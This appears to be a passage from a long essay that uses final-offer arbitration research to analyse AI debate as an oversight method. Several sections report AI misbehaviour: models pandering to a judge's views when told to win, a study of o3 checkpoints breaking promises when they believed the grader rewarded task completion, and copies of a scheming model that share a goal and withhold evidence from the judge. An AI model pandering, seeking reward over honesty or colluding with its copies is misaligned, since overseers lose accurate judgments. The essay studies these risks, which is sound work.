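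All of this assumes that the judge learns nothing from the proposals. Kartik, Squintani and Tinn (2024), in *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games*, show that the proposals may not converge if the judge does learn from them. Suppose the judge starts with an estimate of 100, and two AIs each hold a piece of evidence as reliable as that estimate. One piece points to 130 and the other to 110. If each AI honestly averaged its evidence with the starting estimate, they would propose 115 and 105. A judge who can infer both pieces of evidence from these proposals will estimate 113.3 and pick 115. The more extreme proposal wins, so both AIs have a reason to exaggerate. In one equilibrium they propose 120 and 106.7, which are equally far from 113.3, and each AI wins half the time whatever it proposes.

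The two AIs disagree here, but the judge gains little from their disagreement. Kartik and colleagues prove that, if each party's evidence is informative enough about the other's, the judge does no better in any equilibrium than by making the best use of one party's evidence alone.

### Which kind of party is an AI?

Training on verdicts doesn't determine what an AI comes to want. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists three rival predictions for powerful AIs: they will pursue reward itself, acquire a patchwork of habits suited to different contexts, or have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three kinds of AI could earn high reward in training.

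An AI that seeks only reward has, in effect, an unlimited W. Current models can behave this way when told to persuade. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded the views of four language models on 145 moral and other subjective questions. They then described a judge likely to hold the opposite view and asked each model which side it would defend. The models often abandoned their own view for the judge's, but rarely switched without a description of the judge. Facing an opponent didn't reliably restrain them. Two models switched more often in debate, and the other two in consultancy. The questions had no correct answers and the prompt made winning the goal, so the experiment shows that models will pander when told to win, but not that they are inclined to pander without that instruction.

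An AI may also care about the outcome. If two AIs want opposite things and W is small, they behave like the city and the owner. But two copies of one model may want the same thing. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* contrasts reward-seekers, which would readily expose one another for a reward, with schemers, whose copies share a goal. Suppose both copies want the award to be as high as possible. If winning is worth nothing to them, both ask for the maximum, and the judge has no moderate offer to choose. If W is at least 25.1, competition for the reward leads both to offer the judge's median. For values of W in between, no pair of fixed offers is stable. Final-offer arbitration relies on the parties wanting opposite things, but copies of one model may compete only for the reward.

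Two copies can also agree because they share an honest mistake. Suppose two AIs each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and they agree, their answer has a 94% chance of being right. If they always make the same errors, the chance is 80%, the same as for one AI alone.

An observer who only sees two AIs agree on 115 can't tell which of these explanations is true, but can find out by changing one thing at a time. The middle column of the table is for AIs that want opposite outcomes and whose W is too small for their proposals to converge.

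| Change | AIs that want only to be chosen | AIs that also want an outcome | Honest AIs with a shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's median rises by 15 | Both proposals rise by 15 | Both rise by 15 | No change |
| The judge noise doubles | No change | The gap widens | No change |
| New evidence changes the right answer but not the judge's view | No change | No change | Both proposals move, unless the error hides the evidence |
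| A differently trained AI with the same motives replaces one copy | They still agree | The gap remains | They may disagree |

Moving the judge's view distinguishes honest AIs from the other two kinds, and changing the noise distinguishes those two from each other. Changing the noise can also reveal a hidden interest in the outcome. For example, two opposed AIs with a W of 30 make identical proposals when the noise is 10, but if the noise doubles to 20, their proposals should move about 20 points apart.

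Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a test of the first kind, though not in a debate, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on fabricated documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then put both copies in a situation where finishing a task meant breaking a promise. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through training, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

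A model with a fixed, honest view of what it should do would not have changed its behaviour this much. But Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Varying the judge's noise during training might not reveal the difference either. An AI that cares about real land prices has no reason to care about the award in an exercise, so it would propose the judge's median in exercises and depart from it only when real money was at stake.

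## When does competition between informed parties bring out the truth?

So far, the city and the landowner have been able to predict how the judge would value the land, but they have had no facts that might improve the valuation. Real disputants, like AI debaters, usually know more about the case than the judge. Competition can bring out what the parties know, but only if someone who would gain from correcting a false impression can do so and the judge can recognise the correction.

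### What a judge can learn from two offers

Gibbons (1988) studied the case where the parties have useful information and the judge knows they do. Suppose everyone initially expects the land to be worth 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The city and the owner have both seen the same appraisal, which the judge can't see, and the judge has a separate one. Each appraisal has a typical error of 10.

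If the parties' appraisal is 120, their best estimate is 110, halfway between the appraisal and the initial expectation of 100. In the equilibrium of Kong and colleagues' extension of Gibbons's model, they then offer about 94.7 and 125.3. The judge knows both sides shade their offers by the same amount, so takes the midpoint, 110, and works back to the appraisal of 120. If the judge's own appraisal is 105, the judge averages it with the initial expectation and the parties' appraisal to get 108.3. This is closer to the city's offer of 94.7 than to 125.3, so the city wins.

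If the owner tries to fool the judge by asking for one more point, the midpoint rises by half a point, while the judge's estimate rises by only a third. The owner becomes less likely to win, even though the judge takes the inflated demand at face value. This penalty makes the offers believable. Conventional arbitration has no such penalty, so the judge has to discount what the parties ask for. For the New Jersey police and fire disputes, Kong and colleagues estimate that the expected gap between the offers was more than twice as large under conventional arbitration as under final-offer arbitration, and that final offers conveyed information more than twice as precise.

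But a final-offer judge can't make full use of this information, because the award must equal one of the offers. In the land example, the judge's best estimate after seeing the offers has a typical error of 5.8, while the award has a typical error of 13.6. A judge who saw no offers and could choose any award would typically be off by 7.1, and one who always awarded 100 would typically be off by 10.

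The judge also needs to know how much each side exaggerates. If the owner is cautious and asks for 5 points less than the judge expected, the judge will underestimate the parties' appraisal by 5 points. Kong and colleagues cite surveys in which arbitrators gave more weight to offers that were close together, which suggests that they treat a wide gap as a sign of exaggeration.

When each side has its own private information, a single midpoint can't reveal all of it. Samuelson's *Final-Offer Arbitration Under Incomplete Information* (1991) concludes that outcomes are then only "crudely responsive" to the merits of the case, although the procedure should cost less to run than one that tries to extract everything the parties know. Olszewski's *A Welfare Analysis of Arbitration* (2011) finds that parties request arbitration less often under the conventional format if the arbitrator is good at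 recognising their information, and that final-offer arbitration has a similar advantage if the arbitrator is bad at it. Fewer requests don't imply more accurate awards, so this result doesn't show that final-offer arbitration makes weak judges more accurate. *Optimal Arbitration* finds that conventional arbitration is optimal when one party's loss can be made up by a transfer from the other, and that final-offer arbitration is optimal when it can't and the parties' interests are not too closely aligned.

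### When only one side knows the facts

Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024), in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, analyse a dispute in which one party owes the other money. In the low case, the judge's ideal award is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 300 cents. In the high case, the range is 250 to 500 cents. The claimant knows which case applies, but the payer knows only that the high case has a one-in-three chance. The arbitrator learns the facts at the hearing.

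With evenly spread ideal awards, fully informed parties go to the extremes, as in the standard model. The claimant asks for 300 in the low case and 500 in the high case, and an informed payer would offer 50 or 250. An uninformed payer has to compromise. Let q be the payer's belief that the high case holds, and x the payer's offer. Raising the offer by one cent changes the expected award by (2x − 100)/500 in the low case and by (2x − 500)/500 in the high case. The best offer makes the weighted average of these zero:

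(1 − q)(2x − 100) + q(2x − 500) = 0, so x = 50 + 200q

When q is one third, the payer offers about 117, which is higher than necessary in the low case and too low in the high case. The arbitrator picks this offer 63% of the time in the low case but 23% in the high case. If every dispute went to a hearing, the payer would pay an average of 184 in the low case and 411 in the high case, compared with average ideal awards of 175 and 375. The claimant profits from the payer's ignorance even though the arbitrator is impartial and knows the facts.

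The claimant can also bluff if the parties exchange final offers before they try to settle. In the low case, the claimant asks for 500 instead of 300, hoping the payer will believe the high case is true and offer a generous settlement. The bluff would certainly fail at a hearing, because the midpoint between 117 and 500 is above 300, the highest possible ideal award. A bluffer would be left with 42 after paying 75 for the hearing, compared with an average of 109 for a claimant who had asked for 300. The payer can therefore settle with a bluffer for 42, but will offer 320 if it believes the demand.

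If the payer never believed a demand for 500, nobody would bluff. But then every such demand would be genuine, and the payer would do better to believe it. In equilibrium each side has to be unpredictable. If g is the chance that the payer responds with the low settlement offer, bluffing is no better than honesty when

42g + 320(1 − g) = 109

The payer must therefore make the low offer about three-quarters of the time. Figures from Dorobiala and colleagues imply that claimants in the low case bluff about a quarter of the time. This bluffing hurts honest claimants in the high case, who usually get the low offer too and have to go to a hearing.

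If the settlement talks come first, the claimant can mislead the payer by refusing to settle. The payer expects only high-case claimants to refuse, so the payer's final offer after a refusal is 250. A low-case claimant who refused would then receive an average award of 255, 80 more than the average ideal award. To prevent this, the payer has to offer 180 to settle a low case that would settle for 100 under conventional arbitration. This order also produced more disputes in the laboratory.

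The bluff in this model is aimed at the other party, since the arbitrator learns which case is true before choosing and can't be fooled. If the arbitrator couldn't tell the two cases apart either, a claimant in the low case could ask for 500 and sometimes get it. A judge who doesn't learn the facts independently needs the parties to supply evidence.

### Evidence that the judge can check

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, a party may be vague or keep quiet but can't make false statements, because the judge can check whatever it says.

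Suppose the land is worth 80, 100 or 120, both parties know which, and either can prove any true statement about the value. A sceptical judge can learn the value without competition, by hearing only from the owner, provided that the judge knows what the owner wants and knows that the owner has the evidence. If the land is worth 120, the owner will prove it. If the owner doesn't, the judge can rule out 120, so an owner whose land is worth 100 will prove that it is worth at least 100. If the owner proves nothing, the judge concludes that the land is worth 80.

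Competition becomes useful when the judge is less sophisticated. A naive judge might average the values that nobody has ruled out. If the land is worth 100, the owner proves that it is worth at least 100, and the judge would settle on 110. The city then proves that it is worth at most 100, which leaves only the correct value. Whenever the judge has the wrong figure, the mistake hurts one side, and that side can correct it. Milgrom and Roberts showed that opposed interests can reduce or even remove the need for a sophisticated judge in this way.

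This is probably the most encouraging result for AI debate, because the judge can be much weaker than the parties. But the judge must be able to check the evidence. If the owner could produce an equally convincing proof that the land was worth 120, the naive judge would have no way to choose between the two proofs. An AI's argument that is too complicated for the judge to follow counts only as an assertion here. The parties' interests must also be opposed. If two copies of an AI both had an interest in a high award, neither would reveal evidence that the land is worth at most 100.

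### Missing evidence and limited time

A party may stay silent because it is hiding something or because it has nothing to show. Hyun Song Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), compared an arbitrator who relies on two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Relying on the parties worked better even when the arbitrator's own information was on average as good as theirs, because the arbitrator could place the burden of proof on the right party.

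In a simplified example, the land is equally likely to be worth 80 or 120. If it is worth 120, the owner can prove it 80% of the time. If it is worth 80, the city can prove it 40% of the time. When neither side proves anything, the value is three times as likely to be 80 as 120, so the judge should rule for 80. The judge is then wrong in 10% of cases, compared with 20% for a judge who investigates alone, finds proof 60% of the time and otherwise guesses.

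In this example, the whole advantage depends on the judge knowing which side is more likely to have proof. If both sides could prove their case 60% of the time, the judge would learn nothing from silence and would again be wrong in 20% of cases. A judge who mistakenly put the burden of proof on the city would be wrong in 30%, which is worse than investigating alone. A person judging two AI systems may have little idea what evidence either could have produced.

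Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, in *Debates and Decisions* (2001), considered a listener who doesn't have time to hear everything. Suppose five equally important points bear on whether the owner deserves more money, and each favours either the owner or the city. The judge should choose the side with more points. Both parties know all five, and neither can misrepresent a point, but the judge has time to hear only two.

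If only the owner speaks and raises two points, even the best rule for the judge gives the wrong answer in 4 of the 32 possible combinations. The judge can reduce this to 3 by letting the owner raise one point and the city answer with another, under a rule such as this:

| Point the owner raises | Points that count as an answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

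The owner wins if the city can't give one of the listed answers. If the owner raises point 1 and the city replies with point 3, the judge should rule for the owner, even though the two points are equally important. The city would have used point 2 if it could, so the judge can infer that point 2 also favours the owner. The rule fails only in close cases, where the points divide three to two. For example, if points 1, 3 and 5 favour the owner, the city has an acceptable answer to each and wins even though only two points favour it.

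The improvement from four mistakes to three is modest, and it requires the judge to fix the rule in advance and follow it. But it shows that a judge can learn from the fact that nobody made a particular argument. Formal protocols for AI debate apply this idea to arguments far too long for a judge to read.

### Several advisers, none of them aligned

In the disclosure models above, the parties already have their evidence. Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica (2017) analysed parties who decide in advance what information to produce, as a company does when it designs a drug trial. The judge sees which tests each party chose and interprets the results correctly. If every party can add any further information to what the others provide, extra competitors never make the judge strictly less informed. But they may lead the parties to reveal different facts, which can be less useful for the decision.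 The result also assumes that no party can drown out what another reveals, which is a strong assumption when the judge's time is limited.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a user who consults several AI advisers, none of which has exactly the user's preferences. The main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' preferences comes close to the user's own. In the paper's example, each of a doctor's AI advisers favours one company's drugs, and the biases cancel out if every company has an adviser.

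The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the user does worse than if one adviser had revealed everything. The weighted average of the advisers' outcomes must be worse too, so at least one adviser would have preferred full disclosure. Since that adviser could have told the user everything, the situation was not an equilibrium. If the average preference differs from the user's by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, the user loses at most 2ε compared with a perfectly aligned adviser.

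Competition brings out the truth only if the advisers respond to each other, as Collina and colleagues show with the example of a criminal trial. The defendant is guilty with probability two-thirds. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence always prefers an acquittal, but each cares more about a verdict in its favour when that verdict is correct. If each side plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence clears every innocent defendant and also makes half of the guilty ones look innocent, which is the most it can do before the judge stops believing it. The judge is then wrong a third of the time, as often as if the judge had convicted everyone. A prosecutor who anticipated the defence's strategy would expose the guilty defendants, and in every equilibrium, where each side responds optimally to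 the other, the judge gets every verdict right.

Whether AI advisers meet the condition on preferences can depend on which advisers are present. Suppose there are three drugs, and each company's adviser places an extra value of 0.3 on prescribing that company's drug. With all three advisers, the average bonus is 0.1 for every drug, so the doctor loses nothing. If the third company has no adviser, the average bonus is 0.15 for each of the first two drugs and zero for the third, so the doctor may lose up to 0.15 when the third drug is best.

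Collina and colleagues also suggest that developers may all aim at the user's preferences and miss in random directions, so a large enough group is right on average. With ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, their formula requires about 415 independently trained advisers to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% confidence, which still allows a loss of 0.2. Fewer might be enough in practice, but adding advisers would not average out errors that all the models share.

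In one test, a language model stood in for a human user and rated 1,000 ethical scenarios. Rewording its prompt in 100 ways produced the advisers. The best weighted combination of advisers had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. When the target was people's average film ratings, the reduction was over 70%, though a simple average of the advisers did worse than the best single adviser. These results make the condition more plausible, but rewording a prompt produces only mild misalignment. The tests also measured average error, whereas the theorem limits the largest error.

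The user must also draw correct conclusions from what the advisers reveal, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge is a demanding assumption. They prove a version of their result for a user who sometimes picks an inferior action, but even that user must update their beliefs perfectly. This version's guarantee is also very loose. With only two possible actions, limiting the error in the user's estimates to 0.1 with 90% confidence could take 60 trillion rounds of conversation, although real conversations might need far fewer.

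Another version places fewer requirements on the conversation. The user tests every adviser, then relies only on the one that gives the best results on average. In small simulations of this version, adding a second adviser usually improved results significantly. But the user has to measure the quality of each adviser's results accurately, which is hard when the advisers know more than the user.

The advisers in all these versions care about what the user does, and Collina and colleagues contrast them with AI debaters, who care about winning. Advisers that wanted only to be selected would adapt to any systematic error in the user's tests, just as parties with the same aim adapt to a judge's bias. None would gain by pointing out the error unless the user could check the correction.

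## How do human disputants and arbitrators behave in practice?

In most laboratory experiments, people settle less often under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration, the opposite of what Stevens intended. The procedure has a better record in real disputes, where settlements appear more common and offers closer together. Real arbitrators seem fairly even-handed, partly because both sides help choose them, but a hired advocate can probably sway them.

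### Settlements in the laboratory

Real arbitration systems differ in their arbitrators and in the disputes that reach them, which makes the effect of the rules hard to isolate. Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, avoided this problem by replacing the arbitrator with random draws from a fixed distribution. Pairs of people bargained over how to divide a sum of money. If they failed to agree, the experimenters treated a draw as the arbitrator's ideal award and applied either the conventional or the final-offer rule to it.

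Dorobiala and colleagues found that disputes were about 10 percentage points less common under conventional arbitration than under final-offer arbitration when both rules used the same distribution of draws. The pairs settled much more often when there was no arbitrator and they lost all the money if they failed to agree. They also settled more often under the conventional rule when the draws were more variable, which supports Stevens's idea that uncertainty pushes cautious people to agree. Ashenfelter and colleagues found that the dispute rates in their experiment broadly matched those in comparable real disputes.

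Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, pointed out a weakness in this design. People under the conventional rule saw 100 of the arbitrator's past draws, while those under the final-offer rule saw past pairs of offers and which one had won. The second group never saw an extreme draw, so they may have thought the arbitrator more predictable and felt less pressure to settle. Dickinson gave everyone the same kind of table of 100 draws. Forty-eight pairs of students bargained over $2 in each of 20 two-minute rounds, exchanging only numbers through a computer. The final-offer rule again led to more disputes, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of three tests.

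In all the early experiments, the two sides had the same information and had to stop bargaining before they submitted final offers. Dorobiala and colleagues changed both features. Their 204 subjects played out the scenario from the previous section, in which only the claimant knows whether the low or the high case applies. Under final-offer arbitration, 56% of negotiations ended in a dispute when bargaining came first, compared with 41% under conventional arbitration. When subjects exchanged final offers before bargaining, 37% did, which is not statistically distinguishable from the conventional rate.

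The table shows the dispute rate under final-offer arbitration minus the rate under conventional arbitration, in percentage points. The figures for the other experiments also come from Dorobiala and colleagues.

| Experiment | Bargaining before final offers | Bargaining after final offers |
|---|---|---|
| Ashenfelter and colleagues | +10 | – |
| Dickinson (2004 and 2005) | +5 to +7 | – |
| Deck, Farmer and Zeng (2007) | +12 | – |
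| Dorobiala and colleagues | +15 | −4 |
| Pecorino, Solomon and Van Boening (2024) | +10 | +6 |

The last two experiments differ only in who proposes the settlement. In the last one, the claimant, who knows the facts, proposes it, and the +6 is only marginally significant. Letting people bargain after they see each other's offers therefore seems to remove most of the disadvantage, but there is little evidence that it makes final offers better than the conventional rule. The American Arbitration Association's default rules allow this kind of bargaining, because the parties exchange proposals two weeks before the hearing.

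Many of the extra disputes in Dorobiala and colleagues' experiment came from payers who offered too little. When bargaining came first, 35% of their settlement offers were below what a claimant in the low case should have accepted, compared with 5% under conventional arbitration. Many offered between 100 and 179 cents, which was enough under the conventional rule but short of the 180 needed here. Working out that figure takes several steps of reasoning about what would happen at a hearing, so the difficulty of the calculation may explain these disputes better than the incentives do.

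None of these figures measures honesty. A dispute rate is the share of pairs who failed to agree. The experimenters count a settlement if a claimant in the low case bluffs and the payer gives in, and a dispute if two people sincerely disagree about what a claim is worth and let the arbitrator decide. The subjects settled most often when disagreement meant that neither side got any money, a rule that does nothing to separate good claims from bad ones.

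### How far apart the offers are

The offers are better evidence about whether the rule moderates demands. In Dickinson's experiment the draws had a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 60, so the standard model predicts that risk-neutral parties will offer about 425 and 575. Dickinson reports that final offers in this experiment, and in the one by Ashenfelter and colleagues, were on average about 2.5 standard deviations apart, almost exactly the predicted gap.

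The match may be partly a coincidence. Dickinson's subjects made much the same offers under conventional arbitration, where the offers had no effect on the award. They did so even under a hybrid procedure in which theory predicts that the two sides will make identical offers. They may have followed a rule of thumb, such as asking for a fixed share of the money, whatever the procedure.

The disputants were probably optimistic too. In related experiments, Dickinson asked 30 pairs what number they expected the arbitrator to favour. Those who wanted a low number expected 466 on average, and those who wanted a high one expected 524, although both sides had seen past draws. If each side assumed that the other shared its view, the standard model would put their offers about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The actual gap was only 2.5, so something else, perhaps caution, would have to explain the difference.

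Dickinson suggests that optimism also explains the extra disputes, because an optimist may expect a better result from final offers than from a conventional award. This depends on how far apart the offers are. Suppose they are 425 and 575, and the side that wants a high number believes the draws centre on 524. It expects to win 66% of the time and to receive 523 on average, almost the same as the 524 it would expect from a conventional award. If the offers were 410 and 590, it would expect 528. This kind of optimism makes final offers more attractive only if the offers are more than about 2.5 standard deviations apart. The subjects' offers were roughly that far apart, so optimism alone probably explains few of the extra disputes.

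Real offers are often closer together than theory predicts for risk-neutral parties. New Jersey law sent police pay disputes to final-offer arbitration unless both sides agreed on the conventional kind. For the first three years, 1978 to 1980, Ashenfelter and Bloom found average gaps of 1.8 to 2.8 percentage points between the pay rises the two sides proposed. They estimated the judge noise at about 1 to 3 points, so risk-neutral parties should have made offers 2.5 to 7.5 points apart. Ashenfelter and Dahl, in *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents* (2012), followed the system until 1995 and found that the gap shrank over time.

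In Kong and colleagues' data from the same system, the union's and the employer's offers were also correlated across cases, at 0.57, which suggests that both sides responded to the same features of each case. Those may have been the features that sway arbitrators, whether or not they justified a larger pay rise.

Kong and colleagues provide the best evidence that final-offer arbitration itself moderates offers. They estimate that the gap between the two sides' offers more than doubled under conventional arbitration, which became New Jersey's default in 1996. Dickinson's subjects, however, made similar offers under both rules, probably because a computer drew the conventional award without regard to the offers, whereas real arbitrators may compromise between them.

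### Settlements in real disputes

Farber and Bazerman's *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1987) notes that settlements are much more common where the law prescribes final-offer arbitration than where it prescribes conventional arbitration. This contradicts the laboratory results. The places that chose each rule may differ in other ways, and Dickinson suspects that the reported successes came more from local modifications of the procedure than from the strict final-offer rule. Real parties also have chances to bargain that most laboratory subjects lacked. In New Jersey, for instance, they could adjust their offers during the proceedings.

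Experience also seems to help parties settle. The share of New Jersey police negotiations that ended in arbitration fell from 49% in 1978 to 34% in 1979 and 30% in 1980. Ashenfelter and Bloom thought the parties were learning what arbitrators would award, but expected at least a quarter of negotiations to keep ending in arbitration.

The evidence from baseball is less direct. The prediction that offers stay apart assumes that club owners care only about the expected amount of money. Coleman, Jennings and McLaughlin (1993) questioned that assumption in *Convergence or Divergence in Final-Offer Arbitration in Professional Baseball* and concluded that the prediction fails where the two sides have many other motives for settling. For example, a club may want to stay on good terms with a player it will employ next season. But a settlement reached for that reason doesn't show that the two salary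 proposals had converged, or that either was accurate.

Player statistics and the contracts of similar players are public, so neither side in a baseball dispute has much private information. Overconfidence may explain the remaining disputes better than private information does. Dickinson cites a study by Farmer, Pecorino and Stango in which inexperienced baseball negotiators made more optimistic salary proposals than experienced ones, relative to the salaries predicted from the players' characteristics.

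### How arbitrators weigh offers against facts

In the standard model, the arbitrator forms an opinion from the facts alone. Farber and Bazerman, in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, tested a more flexible model by asking practising arbitrators to decide hypothetical pay disputes. As in Bloom's model, a conventional award is a weighted average of what the facts justify and the midpoint of the offers, but in theirs the offers get more weight when they are close together.

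Suppose the facts justify a 6% rise and the employer offers 4%. If the union asks for 8%, the midpoint of the offers is also 6%, so the arbitrator awards 6% however much weight the offers get. If the union asks for 12%, the midpoint rises to 8%. An arbitrator who always gives the offers half the weight would then award 7%. One who reduces their weight to a fifth because they are so far apart would award 6.4%, so the union would still gain by exaggerating, but much less.

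Kong and colleagues note that the arbitrators in these surveys often reached quite different decisions in identical cases. Judge noise would therefore exist in arbitration even if every party knew exactly what evidence the arbitrator would hear.

*Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration* (Bloom, 1986) examines how practising arbitrators used the conventional rule to decide hypothetical cases modelled on New Jersey police disputes. They tended to split the difference between the offers and showed virtually no sign of using the facts systematically, although much of the variation in their decisions remained unexplained.

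Three years earlier, Ashenfelter and Bloom had drawn a more favourable conclusion from real awards. They estimated arbitrators' views separately from conventional awards and from choices between final offers. For 1980, both methods put the average ideal award at about 8.3%. The standard deviations were 2.1 and 1.5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that arbitrators applied the same standard under both rules, and that conventional awards mostly expressed their own views. But the study had only 20 to 47 conventional cases a year and no record of the offers in them. If the parties had placed their offers on either side of the arbitrator's view, splitting the difference would have produced much the same average.

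Under the final-offer rule, how arbitrators decide what is fair matters more than whether they compromise, since one who leans toward the midpoint still picks the same offer. Ashenfelter and Bloom found that police tended to get larger pay rises where local incomes had grown faster, at least in 1979 and 1980, but the effects of a town's taxes, debts and existing salaries changed from year to year. In casual conversations, they heard arbitrators' behaviour described as "following the herd" or "looking up and down the street". Kong and colleagues found something similar over a longer period. Awards were higher where other towns in the county had recently received high awards and where there was more property to tax, but a town's credit rating made no clear difference.

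An arbitrator who follows recent awards nearby is easier to predict, which should help the parties settle. But one mistaken award can influence the next, so arbitrators may come to agree with each other without becoming more accurate.

### How to read a win rate

New Jersey arbitrators chose the police union's offer in about two-thirds to three-quarters of cases between 1978 and 1980, which led some people to question the arbitrators' impartiality. Ashenfelter and Bloom's simpler explanation was that the unions won often because they asked for little.

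The table compares the average offers with the average award in conventional cases, a rough measure of what arbitrators thought fair. The predicted win rate is based on the assumptions that arbitrators' views of a fair award had the same average and spread as those awards, and that both sides made the average offer in every case.

| Year | Employers' offer | Unions' offer | Midpoint | Conventional award | Predicted union wins | Actual union wins |
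|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 5.0% | 7.1% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 58% | 68% |
| 1979 | 6.5% | 8.3% | 7.4% | 8.6% | 70% | 65% |
| 1980 | 5.7% | 8.5% | 7.1% | 8.3% | 70% | 73% |

In 1979 and 1980 the unions asked for about what arbitrators awarded when they could choose freely, while employers offered much less, so impartial arbitrators would have chosen the unions' offers about 70% of the time. This prediction is less accurate for 1978, the only year in which Ashenfelter and Bloom's statistical test rejected equal treatment of the two sides. They suspect confusion about the new system was the cause, including a dispute over whether a state limit on municipal spending applied to police pay. The comparison with those awards is imperfect in every year, because arbitrators could choose freely only when both sides had agreed to that rule.

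The unions' victories did not bring unusually high pay. Final-offer awards averaged about the same as conventional awards in 1978, a percentage point less in 1979 and slightly less in 1980. Bloom's *The Effect of Final-Offer Arbitration on the Salaries of Municipal Police Officers* found that arbitrated police salaries did not differ significantly from negotiated ones.

Final-offer awards also varied less than conventional awards, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points in 1980 compared with 2.1. Stevens expected his rule to frighten the parties by making the outcome riskier. It would have done so if the offers had been as far apart as the standard model predicts for risk-neutral parties, but they were close enough together that final-offer arbitration was less risky than conventional arbitration.

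Counting wins is a poor test of fairness, as the land dispute showed. A cautious owner won 72% of the time before an unbiased judge but received slightly less than the land was worth. When the judge was biased by 15 points in the owner's favour, both offers rose by 15 points, so each side would have won half the time. Someone who counted wins would conclude that the unbiased judge favoured the owner and that the biased judge was fair. Ashenfelter and Bloom warn against this mistake in *The Pitfalls in Judging Arbitrator Impartiality by Win-Loss Tallies Under Final-Offer Arbitration*. It is just as easy to make with the win rates in US medical billing disputes.

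One side may also win more often because it predicts arbitrators better, or because it cares about something besides the award. Ashenfelter and Dahl cite a 2006 study by Alexandre Mas, who found that New Jersey police performed worse after losing in arbitration, especially when the award was far below what they had asked for. A town that foresaw this would have reason to offer more, and would then win more often.

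Employers won 39% of cases from 1978 to 1995, and their win rate moved toward one half over time. Even so, New Jersey changed its default rule in 1996, according to Kong and colleagues, because of a perception that the final-offer rule led to wages more favourable to unions.

### How the parties choose the arbitrator

New Jersey's arbitrators had a reason to be even-handed, since the parties could reject them. A state commission sent both sides the same list of seven names for each case. Each side could strike three names and rank the other four, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking took the case. Arbitrators earn fees from this work, so one with a reputation for favouring unions would soon lose business.

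Orley Ashenfelter's *Arbitrator Behavior* (1987) surveyed the evidence that arbitrators are "statistically exchangeable", meaning that it makes no systematic difference who hears a case. Ashenfelter and Dahl later compared 42 New Jersey arbitrators and detected no differences in how readily they sided with employers. Kong and colleagues found no differences in the size of the arbitrators' awards. But Ashenfelter and Dahl's test may have missed some of the most partial arbitrators, because it left out those who had always chosen the same side. The method can't estimate how strongly those arbitrators leaned.

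Suppose both sides know that the seven candidates favour rises of 4%, 5%, 5.5%, 6%, 6.5%, 7% and 8%. The union strikes the three lowest and the employer strikes the three highest, which leaves the arbitrator who favours 6%. If candidates' views follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the remaining arbitrator's view is less than half that of a candidate picked at random. Selection can therefore remove much of the noise from differences between arbitrators, but not the noise in how each arbitrator judges a particular case.

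Striking names can't remove an error that all the candidates share. If all seven favour two points more than is fair, so will the one who remains. In AI debate, developers normally choose the judge, so the debaters can't strike one with a known bias. Developers may also use the same model for every case, and then any error it makes consistently will affect all of the debaters' training.

### What a hired expert can do

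Unions and employers could also hire an expert, usually a lawyer, to prepare and present their case. Ashenfelter and Dahl collected 896 final-offer cases and compared how often employers won with and without this help:

| | Union without an expert | Union with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Employer without an expert | 41% | 19% |
| Employer with an expert | 71% | 45% |

Hiring an expert made a large difference when the other side had none. After allowing for the average of the two offers, Ashenfelter and Dahl estimate that it was equivalent to moving the arbitrator's ideal award in the client's favour by about two-thirds of the judge noise. The effect was about the same size for both sides, so it almost cancelled out when both hired experts.

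This puts the parties in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by hiring an expert whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither hired one. In the mid-1980s an expert cost a union about $5,000 and an employer up to $15,000. A permanent 1% rise for one officer was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000, so hiring an expert made sense even for a force of five to ten officers. Both sides had experts in 31% of cases in 1978 and in 82% by 1995.

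Employers were slower than unions to learn this. An employer that had faced a union's expert without one of its own was 26 percentage points more likely to hire one the next time if it had lost than if it had won. In the first four years, the gap between the two sides' offers was over 40% larger when the employer had no expert, probably because these employers offered too little, not realising how far the union's expert would move the arbitrator.

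The experts may have achieved their results by persuading arbitrators, or by predicting what a particular arbitrator would think and advising their clients to make better offers. Ashenfelter and Dahl's findings fit both explanations. The researchers also acknowledge that parties may have hired experts when they believed their case was strong, in which case the figures overstate the experts' contribution.

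If persuasion was the main reason, a judge who is reasonably fair between two equally skilled advocates may still make serious errors when one is more skilled. Two copies of the same AI model should start out equally skilled, so their persuasiveness might cancel out as the lawyers' did, unless the wrong answer is easier to argue for.

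## What happens when arbitrators are overloaded?

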